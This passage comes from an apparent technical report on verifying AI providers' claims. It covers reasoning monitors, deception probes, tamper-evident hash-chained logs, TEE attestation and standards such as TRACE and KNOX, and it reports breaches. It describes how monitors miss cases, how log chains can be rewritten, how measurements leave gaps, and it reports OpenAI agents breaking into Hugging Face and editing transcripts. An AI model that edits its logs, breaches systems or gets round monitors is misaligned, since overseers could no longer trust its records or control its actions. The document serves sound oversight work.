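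Their study of security flaws had produced some evidence that the model used the information it described. They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury judged 42% of the 14-billion-parameter model's analyses correctly, whereas always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

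The jury unanimously accepted a claim in one of these analyses that null characters in a string would cause a program to write past the end of its memory buffer. But the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the buffer was large enough. Two human reviewers agreed with each other much more often than the jury agreed with either of them (a kappa of 0.56 against about 0.15). People could make better use of the same material, so the jury's failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

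In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added a hint to multiple-choice questions, falsely stating that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. This time, a monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But checking whether the final answer was the hinted one would have worked just as well, so the test didn't show that the reasoning helped.

They also looked for the part of the model responsible for the effect. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer returned. If $m$ is the score of the correct option minus that of the hinted one, the share restored is

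$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}.$$

If the margin is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, then $R = 3/6 = 0.5$. An initial scan seemed to find places where copying restored more in the affected cases than in matched unaffected ones, but further tests didn't confirm this. None of the seven analyses isolated a compact mechanism. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of cases, but this doesn't establish how the hint affected the computation.

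Li and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim should list every link it depends on and say which have evidence and which are only assumptions. By this standard, the experiment would support using the monitor to flag similar answers, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

Some tools turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which Claude's activations indicated that it was being tested, although Claude hadn't said so. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

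The individual statements in these descriptions are less reliable. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from an open Qwen model, then checked whether the rebuilt activation got worse. The activation got worse for only about 2% of the claims. The test probably misses some claims that matter, so the true share may be higher. In Sinha's tests, one description mentioned a savings balance during a task about a calendar. An investigator can use such descriptions as leads, but each claim needs separate confirmation.

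### The case for using these signals in production

A probe can be useful even if the provider doesn't know exactly what it measures, as long as it catches enough of the right cases and there is another check on its alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers include a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and human responders. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also developed systems in which probes pass suspicious exchanges to a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

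With this arrangement, false alarms take up much less of the human staff's time. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 108 of 10,000 requests, eight of them harmful. The reviewing model would read only those, or about 1% of the traffic. If it kept all eight harmful requests and cleared 95 of the harmless ones, the staff would receive 13 alarms, eight of them correct.

There is also evidence that probes catch things that text monitors miss. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes for sabotage and deception outperformed every text monitor that could see only a model's actions. The probes cost a fraction as much to run and didn't need access to the model's reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes caught instances of cheating that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it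 has a commercial interest in the result.

These probes still need testing under the conditions in which they will run. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. A probe's measured accuracy also depends on how the data were labelled. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label their data and left out passages it hadn't labelled, so their results partly measure agreement with that model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends validating the complete alarm policy against operational requirements as well as reporting the probe's AUROC.

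The evidence for monitoring written reasoning is probably stronger. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some evaluations, researchers changed the model's situation and tested whether a monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. Others tested whether the monitor could identify the steps the model took or predict a property of its output. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning was substantially more effective than reading only the actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

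In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, since the monitor wasn't running at the time. The evaluation group METR also found that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Activation records that the agents couldn't edit would have given investigators another source of evidence.

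Reasoning text may become less useful for monitoring as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining helps models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some later training can increase their control over what they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A verifier should therefore ask for test results from the current model, because a monitor that worked well on its predecessor may miss more on the new one.

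## Keeping logs that cannot be changed unnoticed

A probe score can pass every test in the last section and still be worthless as evidence if someone can edit the log afterwards. The provider has the most obvious motive to edit it, but others might too. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents had altered some of the transcripts that METR examined. It is hard to stop whoever controls a disk from changing its contents, so most logging schemes aim only to let outsiders detect the change.

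### What one entry contains

Suppose a provider runs a deception probe on every request and flags scores above 0.80. One log entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | req-000417 | To match the entry to a bill, a complaint or a test request |
| Time | 14 November 2026, 09:32:07 UTC | To tell whether the entry falls within the dates of the claim |
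| Model hash | 8c1f… | To compare the model with the one the regulator evaluated |
| Settings hash | 52ab… | To detect a change in the system prompt, filters, sampling or number format |
| Signal values | Deception score 0.91 | To check the verdict or try another threshold |
| Probe version | Hash of the probe and its layer, tensor, token position and threshold | To know what produced the score |
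| Previous entry's hash | e07d… | To fix the entry's place in the log |
| Signature | Made with the provider's private key | To show who issued the entry |

The software must write these fields in one fixed order and format before hashing them, because even one extra space changes the hash. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a standard log format for AI agents that uses an existing rule for this, RFC 8785, and the common hash function SHA-256. The format requires fields for the agent's identity, its action, the outcome and a trust level, but signatures are optional.

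Entries like this take up little space. At 500 bytes each, a million requests a day would fill about 91 gigabytes in six months.

### How the chain exposes a change

A toy hash shows how the entries depend on each other. Reduce each entry to its score times 100, $x_t$, and calculate its hash from that number and the previous hash, keeping only the last two digits:

$$h_t = (7h_{t-1} + x_t) \bmod 100, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

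Three requests score 0.91, 0.12 and 0.31. The first hash is 91. The second is 49, the last two digits of 7 × 91 + 12 = 649, and the third is 74, the last two digits of 7 × 49 + 31 = 374. A month later, the provider decides to hide the alarm on the first request by changing its score to 0.11.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
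| 1 | 0.91 | 91 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 49 | 0.12 | 89 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 74 | 0.31 | 54 |

If the provider changes only the first score, anyone can detect the change, because entry 1 now hashes to 11 while entry 2 still lists the previous hash as 91. Correcting entry 2 changes its hash to 89, so the provider has to correct entry 3 as well. The chain is then consistent again, and the provider can sign the new entries with its key. A verifier who sees only this version will find nothing wrong, but one who wrote down the final hash, 74, in November will notice that the chain now ends in 54.

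So somebody other than the provider has to hold the latest hash, often called the tip. The documentation for *cMCP*, a tool that logs what AI agents do, describes the same problem with signatures, since anyone with a software signing key can rebuild a valid chain after the fact. Keeping the key in secure hardware is one remedy. An outside copy of the tip still works if the key leaks or someone later breaks the signature scheme, as long as the hash function remains secure.

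The toy hash isn't secure, because the provider could also change the third score to 0.51 and bring the tip back to 74. SHA-256 has $2^{256}$ possible outputs, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs that give the same output.

A tip protects only the entries that come before it, so a provider that sends the verifier one every midnight can rewrite the day's log until then. The tip shows that the day's entries existed by midnight, but not that their timestamps are correct. The verifier can stop the provider from preparing a log in advance by sending it a fresh random number each morning to include in the next entry.

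A verifier who holds only the tip can detect a change but can't recover the original log. Recovery requires someone outside to keep a full copy. An early draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, gives this job to an "evidence custodian" independent of the AI agent's operator. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source audit trail that the vendor runs and its customers can verify.

To check one old entry against the latest hash in a long chain, a verifier has to recalculate every hash after that entry. Large public logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree instead, where each hash covers the two below it. The verifier then needs only about 20 hashes to check one entry in a log of a million, and the provider doesn't have to reveal the other entries.

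### False and missing entries

An intact chain shows that the log hasn't changed since the provider handed over the tip, but not that the log was right to begin with, because the provider could have written 0.11 in November. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, acknowledges the same limit in a system that makes AI agents collect signed statements (for example, that a piece of software passed its tests) before they act.

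The chain also doesn't show that the provider logged every request. Numbering the entries would reveal deleted ones, but not requests that never reached the logger, because those were never numbered. The verifier can check for missing requests by sending its own through ordinary accounts and looking for them in the log. If the provider leaves out a random 5% of requests, the chance that 60 test requests all appear is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. This won't catch a provider that leaves out only certain customers or one data centre, unless the tests cover them too.

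### Models that change while people use them

The model hash in the example normally changes only when the provider deploys a new version. But some models keep learning from the data they process, so their hash may change many times a day, and a new hash doesn't indicate whether the change matters. For such models, Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes an audit packet consisting of how far the model's behaviour has diverged, a hash of its state and a timestamp.

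Behavioural divergence measures how much the model's answers have changed on a fixed set of reference inputs. If $p_{t-1}(y\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to answer $y$ on input $x_i$ before an update, and $p_t(y\mid x_i)$ is the probability afterwards, the divergence is

$$\delta_t = \sum_i \sum_y p_{t-1}(y\mid x_i)\,\ln\frac{p_{t-1}(y\mid x_i)}{p_t(y\mid x_i)}.$$

Suppose there is one reference input with two possible answers, and an update changes their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%. The divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4) \approx 0.092$. If the probabilities stay the same, the divergence is zero.

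The state hash covers the new weights $W_t$, the previous hash and a hash of the training data $B_t$ used in the update:

$$h_t = \text{Hash}\big(W_t \,\|\, h_{t-1} \,\|\, \text{Hash}(B_t)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining the data end to end. The outside validator holds the tip. When Nagaraj changed the weights by 0.01 at step 3 of a ten-step chain, all eight hashes from that step onwards changed.

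A log of how far the weights have moved is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. A language model turns its scores into probabilities by comparing them with each other, so raising every score by 10 leaves the probabilities unchanged. An update that did this could move the weights a long way without changing any answers. Nagaraj also compared pairs of changes that moved the weights the same distance in different directions, and found that one direction caused about 2.3 times as much behavioural divergence as the other.

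Logging every small update would be impractical for a large model, so the software adds up the divergence and writes a packet only when the total since the last one passes a threshold. In simulations of 500 updates, a frozen model produced no packets, a slowly changing one produced 29 and a fast-changing one produced 128. A second rule raises an alarm when divergence stays above its normal level $\kappa$. It keeps a running score,

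$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \delta_t - \kappa),$$

which returns to zero during ordinary learning and climbs during a sustained shift. It detected hidden changes of three sizes after seven, one and zero steps, and raised no false alarms in 150 honest runs of 5,000 steps.

The running total of divergence can badly understate how far a model has drifted. For small updates, divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Ten equal steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 1 unit, add up to 10, but the divergence between the first model and the last is about 100. Nagaraj warns that the total measures activity and doesn't bound the overall change. A verifier should also ask for the divergence from the model it originally approved.

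A validator that receives no packets also cannot tell whether the provider is hiding them or the model is frozen. Nagaraj proposes that the validator query the live model with secret test inputs and compare the answers with those of the approved model. The inputs have to be secret because a provider that knew them could train the model to keep those answers unchanged. Nagaraj proves that sufficiently small changes will escape detection even with secret inputs.

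All of these simulations used a classifier with 24 weights and 80 reference inputs. The hash chain should work just as well for a large language model, but choosing reference inputs that represent everything such a model does would be much harder.

### TRACE and Traccia

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to standardise records of what AI agents do. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and the secure-computing company OPAQUE developed it and introduced it in June 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over the standard's governance.

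The project's description of *TRACE v0.1*, still a draft, includes a full example record for an agent that processes payments:

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Model | Developer, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of secure hardware and a fingerprint of the software loaded into it |
| Policy | Hash of the rules the agent must follow, and whether the software enforces them |
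| Data class | A label such as "confidential" |
| Tool transcript | Number of calls the agent made to outside tools, and a hash of them |
| Build provenance | Where the software came from |
| Appraisal | Result from a service that checked the hardware evidence |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in a public, append-only registry |

The record also contains a timestamp, an agent identifier and a public key. TRACE reuses existing standards for most of this. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, notes that the roles of attester, verifier and relying party come from RFC 9334, the architecture with the passport analogy.

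cMCP, the software that produces the records today, covers less than the example suggests. It sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy. Siddique (2026), its lead advocate, explains in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that a record currently covers which tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call and which policy was loaded. The example includes a hash of the weights of one of Anthropic's Claude models, but the fields that *cMCP* lists for its own records don't include a model hash. A company that uses Claude over the internet couldn't calculate the hash itself, because it doesn't have the weights.

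A verifier should also check the settings in a TRACE record before relying on it. In "advisory" mode, cMCP logs a forbidden call but allows it, and in "silent" mode it neither logs nor blocks anything. Its automatic setting falls back to ordinary software if it finds no secure hardware. By default, cMCP signs one record per session, so a customer who wants evidence about individual calls has to ask for it. Calls that don't pass through cMCP won't appear in the record.

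The example record contains no data from inside the model, such as activations, probe scores or expert routing. Mboizi (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that TRACE doesn't record a model's chain of thought or prove that its decisions were correct, safe or lawful. A TRACE record could support a claim about the settings an agent ran under, but a provider that wanted to prove something about its deception probe would need a separate log of the probe's scores.

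Mboizi also reports that TRACE includes post-quantum security, but the example record contains a key for P-256, which a large quantum computer could break. A verifier should therefore check the key in the actual record.

The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in TRACE's first ten weeks. Downloads include automated installations and tests, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies rely on the records. Siddique, who works for OPAQUE, concedes that a format tends to change to suit its largest implementer.

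Traccia starts from ordinary monitoring data collected with OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for tracing requests through software. It combines these traces with the results of safety checks in a hashed ledger, then packages the evidence under the relevant articles of the EU AI Act, including 12, 19 and 26(6). The hashes reveal changes to the log only if someone outside the organization that keeps it has a copy of them, and filing a log under Article 12 doesn't show that the system complies with that article.

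### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act has its own meanings for "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and "deployer", the organisation that uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool built on another company's language model, the tool's maker is the provider and the bank is the deployer, while the company that runs the language model may be neither.

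Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the systems after they go on sale, and oversee their operation. For a model that keeps learning, a record of how far its behaviour has diverged could help show when a modification had become substantial.

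Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one category of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that finds a face in a crowd. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, mistakenly applies similar items to every high-risk system.

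Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (text reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act*). Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. BAUER GROUP notes that Article 26(6) also sets a six-month minimum for deployers.

None of these duties applies yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. An amendment in July postponed the start date of 2 August 2026 given in an older summary of the Act's *Article 19*.

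Articles 12 and 19 don't require any signal from inside the model, and they don't mention hash chains, signatures or outside custody. *Record keeping*, a compliance guide, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A company that already runs a probe might have to log the probe's alarms, since these would help identify risks, but the text doesn't require companies to build one.

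*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticizes ordinary logs for a different reason. It argues that recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors isn't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. On this view, the log of a credit decision should also show whether the bank employee who approved it had really reviewed it.

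### Keeping logs without keeping people's words

Privacy law often requires companies to delete personal data, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. The usual solution is to put only a hash of the prompt and answer in the chain and store the text elsewhere, so the provider can delete the text without breaking the chain. The *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026) does this for a model's reasoning, and both it and the IETF draft have "redaction receipts" for removed fields. In the draft, a receipt keeps the SHA-256 hash of the original value.

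A plain hash doesn't always hide the text it was computed from. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, and a graphics processor can hash them all within seconds, so anyone with the log could recover a deleted phone or ID number. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the provider deletes the random number along with the text.

The signals need protection as well. If a provider deletes a prompt but keeps its token-by-token routing log, someone could still recover the prompt from the log. A single probe score reveals much less, but a high score for "self-harm" next to a customer's name is still sensitive.

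Zero-retention contracts, in which the company running a model agrees not to keep a customer's prompts or answers, create a related conflict. Article 19 allows exceptions to the six-month minimum where EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise, but it makes none for private contracts. However, it covers only logs under the provider's control, and it's unclear how that applies to a company that has designed its service never to hold any logs.

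The customer can keep the text and the random number while the company running the model keeps the hash, the probe score and the other fields. The contract would have to let the company keep those fields. In a dispute, the customer can produce both the text and the random number, and the verifier can check that they match the hash. If nobody keeps the text, a verifier can still confirm that the log contained a score of 0.91 in November, but can't find out what the user asked or whether the probe was right.

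## Attesting the serving software with secure hardware

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but not entries that were false from the start. A trusted execution environment (TEE) helps guard against false entries by signing a fingerprint of the software that writes the log. If that software includes the probe and the logger, and the verifier has examined its source code, the provider will find it much harder to invent a score.

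### How a machine proves what it loaded

Most TEEs for AI are confidential virtual machines. An ordinary virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others, and the operator's software can read its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the operator's software can't access. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

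Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how such a machine builds up its fingerprint, known as a measurement. During start-up, the machine hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the result with the value already in a protected register. If $r$ is the register's value and $c$ is the next piece of software, then

$$r_{\text{new}} = \text{Hash}\big(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{Hash}(c)\big).$$

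The final value depends on every piece and on the order in which they loaded, much like the last hash in a chained log.

A verifier can then check the machine in four steps:

1. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
2. The hardware signs a report containing the nonce, the measurement and the versions of its own firmware.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and checks the nonce to make sure the report isn't an old one.
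4. The verifier compares the measurement with the published fingerprint of the approved software.

A user's app can run the same check before it sends a prompt. The firmware versions matter because researchers regularly find flaws in TEEs. Once a chip maker fixes a flaw, a verifier should stop trusting machines that run the old firmware, even though their signatures are still valid.

The fourth step works only if somebody can connect the fingerprint to source code that people have read. The best way is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published code and get exactly the same file, but few projects manage this. A common alternative is to have an outside build service, such as GitHub Actions, sign a statement that it produced the file from that code. The verifier then has to trust the build service too.

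The third step relies on the chip maker. Anyone with access to the maker's keys could certify a false identity and produce a valid report for a machine that doesn't exist. Gloria Z considers this reliance the hardest part of the method to accept, especially for an international treaty, because rival governments would have to trust the same few companies.

### From the processor to the model

Large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory outside the processor's protection. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode with its own key and signed report. The program that starts the virtual machine collects this report. The processor and GPU set up an encrypted connection, so someone watching the link between them sees only scrambled data. A model that runs on eight GPUs needs eight reports.

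The weights usually load after the machine has started, so the launch measurement doesn't cover them automatically. The measured software has to hash them and add the result to the signed evidence. If it hashes the weights before converting them to a more compact number format, the hash won't cover the converted numbers that the model uses. Gloria Z warns that a badly specified scheme could give two very different models the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

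The developer can also encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. A host that loaded different software couldn't decrypt the weights, so it couldn't run the model.

Settings are easy to leave out of a measurement, but a start-up option can turn off a safety filter without changing the program file. If the measurement covers only the file, the attestation report will be the same whether the filter is on or off. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the system that Meta uses for features such as message summaries. The auditors found 28 issues, including eight that could have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. Gloria Z notes that the auditors heavily emphasized incomplete measurements.

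The company Tinfoil deals with this by including a configuration file in the launch measurement. A small program runs first, enforces the file's requirements and collects the GPU reports. But even a complete measurement covers only what the machine loaded. An attacker who later takes control of the operating system can change how the software behaves without changing the launch measurement. Designers therefore remove anything that could alter a running machine, such as remote login and tools for installing software.

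### A receipt for the whole system

Camargo proposes combining these checks in a signed receipt:

$$R = \text{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\, H(I),\, H(S),\, H(C),\, t\big).$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $\theta$ the weights, $I$ the runtime policy (any steering and filtering), $S$ the sampler settings, $C$ the serving code, $t$ the time and $K$ the signing key. The proposal is a concept that Camargo hasn't built. A regulator who approved a system in October could compare the four hashes in a November receipt with the approved ones. Leaving out any item would create a gap:

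| Missing item | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Weights | A different model running under the same code and settings |
| Runtime policy | A disabled filter, or a hidden rule that favours one brand |
| Sampler settings | A change in how often the model gives its less likely answers |
| Serving code | Almost anything, including false values for the other hashes |
| Time | An old receipt from a period when the system complied |

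In November 2026, an intruder exploited the first of these gaps at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open models. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), the intruder replaced the weights behind one of its services with a public copy modified to stop refusing requests. The modified model answered users for about 53 hours. On one test of harmful prompts, refusals fell from 98 out of 100 to 1, and on another from 304 out of 313 to 2.

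The intruder didn't change the chat template, the tokenizer or the serving configuration, and the model's scores on two capability benchmarks were unaffected. A receipt covering everything except the weights would have matched throughout.

The sampler can matter almost as much. Suppose the first token determines whether a model refuses a request, and at a temperature of 1 the model assigns a probability of 70% to refusal and 30% to compliance. Temperature is a sampler setting that controls randomness, and changing it leaves the weights the same. Lowering it to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the model refuses $0.49/(0.49+0.09) \approx 84\%$ of the time. Raising it to 2 reduces the refusal rate to about 60%.

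Including the verifier's nonce in the receipt would show that the machine produced the receipt after receiving the nonce, even if the machine's clock was wrong.

Camargo's receipt doesn't include the prompt or the answer. It could show that an approved system was running at 10:00 on 14 November, but not that this system wrote a particular answer. To show that, the software would have to add a hash of each text to the receipt, computed with a random number to protect privacy. The receipt would then be close to the per-output certificate that Ansari estimates is five to ten years away.

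### Proving that a monitor ran without showing the prompts

Suppose a provider includes its deception probe, the probe's threshold and the logger in the measured software. A user's prompt arrives encrypted, and only the software inside the TEE can decrypt it. The software runs the model and the probe, then sends the encrypted answer to the user and a signed daily summary to the regulator. The summary might list 200,000 requests answered, all of them scored and 85 flagged.

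The regulator checks the attestation and reads the source code to make sure that no request can reach the model without passing through the probe. This supports the claim that the probe scored every request on that machine, without the regulator or the provider's staff having to read any prompts. The tests described earlier are still needed to establish whether the probe detects deception.

Gloria Z made the case for this approach in a June 2026 post, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates international limits on AI development. The views are her own. She argues that a regulator can check how software handles data without seeing the data, so people are wrong to treat privacy and the prevention of misuse as opposites. The software could send flagged prompts to a second private system that decides what to do about them. It could also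 enforce an age limit by accepting a cryptographic proof of age, so the provider never learns who the user is.

Her second argument is that companies already have a reason to build and maintain these systems, because customers want privacy, so regulators could add their own checks to them. Zero-knowledge proofs, the main cryptographic alternative, can give a stronger guarantee about which model produced an output, but they slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

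Detailed reports can still leak information. The CounterSEVeillance attacks used performance counters to recover secrets from inside a TEE. A regulator who asks for detailed counter readings to check what a chip is doing may therefore weaken the privacy that made the TEE attractive.

Coverage is a bigger weakness. The operator of an attested machine can start a second virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitor, and the first can't detect it. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, that hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden part performs $100 \times 10^{15} = 10^{17}$ operations a second and reaches $10^{24}$, a strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in

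$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}.$$

A verifier would need evidence about the whole site, such as power readings, to look for the missing 1%. The power studies described earlier suggest that such a small share would be hard to find. Gloria Z considers this a problem with no settled solution.

### KNOX checks an agent's actions

An attested monitor can also block actions. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents one built for regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The EU AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one such sandbox.

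Suppose a user asks an agent to collect product reviews, summarise them and email the summary to a colleague. KNOX handles the request in three steps:

1. Before the agent acts, KNOX writes a policy manifest for the request. This lists the regulations that apply, the tools the agent should call and their order, the permitted system calls (requests to the operating system), and any conditions for stopping.
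2. A reference monitor compares each action with the manifest and blocks anything that doesn't match. If one of the reviews contains a planted instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger, the monitor should stop that email.
3. KNOX records every action and every decision to allow or block it in an execution graph, which shows how the steps and their data are connected.

The TEE signs evidence of all three, so regulators in several countries can check the same record without seeing the model's weights or having to trust the company or one another. Duddu and colleagues tested a prototype on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, using single-agent and multi-agent tasks, and found that attestation added less than 1% to the running time. A provider would also need resources for the checks themselves.

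Some of those checks are more reliable than others. The monitor can compare a tool call with a list exactly. But to decide whether an action complies with privacy law, KNOX uses a language model that considers the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data and the conditions for sharing it. The signature can show that the model approved an email, but not that the approval was correct. Some compliance monitors give the same verdict when the rule is reversed, so a regulator should test the model separately.

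KNOX is designed for attackers who plant instructions in web pages and other outside sources. Duddu and colleagues assume that the models are standard open-weight models from trusted public sources, so the tests don't show how KNOX would perform with a model that was trying to evade the monitor. They also exclude physical attacks, but people with physical access to a machine have defeated protections of this kind. A verifier therefore needs to know who holds the hardware as well as what it runs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* examines the question of who holds the hardware.

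### Which providers offer attested inference

Ansari found no mention of confidential inference at OpenAI or Anthropic in documentation from 22 May 2026. Google and AWS rented out confidential machines, but neither offered attestation through its main service for running models. Ansari concluded that the technology was ready but providers had not built it into their products.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all had versions of this attestation in production for consumer services. Outsiders can't necessarily check these systems, though. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, notes that Google's system is closed-source and that Google provides no program file for inspection. A verifier might confirm that the software's fingerprint hasn't changed without knowing what the software does.

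Anthropic published a white paper on confidential inference, but *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy. The white paper is consistent with Ansari's finding because it presents a research design, not a service customers can use.

In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated software looks for misuse across a customer's related requests, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. The prompts stay on the customer's own systems or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. The system covers business and developer customers but not ordinary ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

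This is close to Gloria Z's idea of monitoring without reading, but the August announcement doesn't mention TEEs or attestation. A customer with only that description would have to trust OpenAI's account of what the software does. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that remote attestation could support safety checks of this kind and provide stronger guarantees than a policy alone.

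OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper in September. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) links to white papers from both OpenAI and Anthropic and reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. A provider's statement that it is testing a system is weak evidence about the service customers currently receive. A regulator should ask for an attestation report from the live service and the source code of the software fingerprinted in that report.

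Several smaller companies, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, already sell private inference. NEAR AI lets a customer request signed reports for a named model. These companies have a small share of the market. Miller estimates that TEE providers account for 0.5% or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass daily through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers.

### What went wrong at Phala

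Two of these companies had breaches in November 2026. The first was discovered because researchers at the security company Dragos had spent months sending AI services about two million prompts containing fake passwords for cloud accounts. If anyone tried to use one of the passwords, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from. At least three providers showed signs of leaking data, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

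In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and stopped listing 125 model services as keeping no customer data, some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers by 1 December, but Miller says Phala was apparently one of them, and OpenRouter's figures show no traffic to Phala after 11 November.

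Phala's business is private inference, but Miller reports that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The intruder also got through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller concludes that the TEE should have prevented the leak if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar cases in which customers' requests passed through software left in bypass mode.

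Besides checking that a report from one of the provider's machines is valid, the verifier therefore has to confirm that the report comes from the machine handling the requests and that its measurement rules out any bypass. The fake passwords provided an independent check because they tested what happened to real requests without relying on the provider's certificates.

### What went wrong at NEAR AI

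At NEAR AI, the vulnerable software was inside the protected machine. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source engine that ran its models, and then reached other systems. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents, which weren't running in a TEE. On 8 November, the intruder could also have seen requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

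Attestation worked as designed but did not prevent the breach, because the approved software running on the server contained the flaw. If a probe and logger had been running on that server, the intruder might have been able to alter their results before the machine signed them. A verifier should therefore treat anything the compromised machine signed at any time during the breach as suspect, even if every signature is valid.

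NEAR AI closed the intruder's access, fixed the vulnerability and replaced the affected credentials. It also revoked two customers' access keys that had been exposed in logs.

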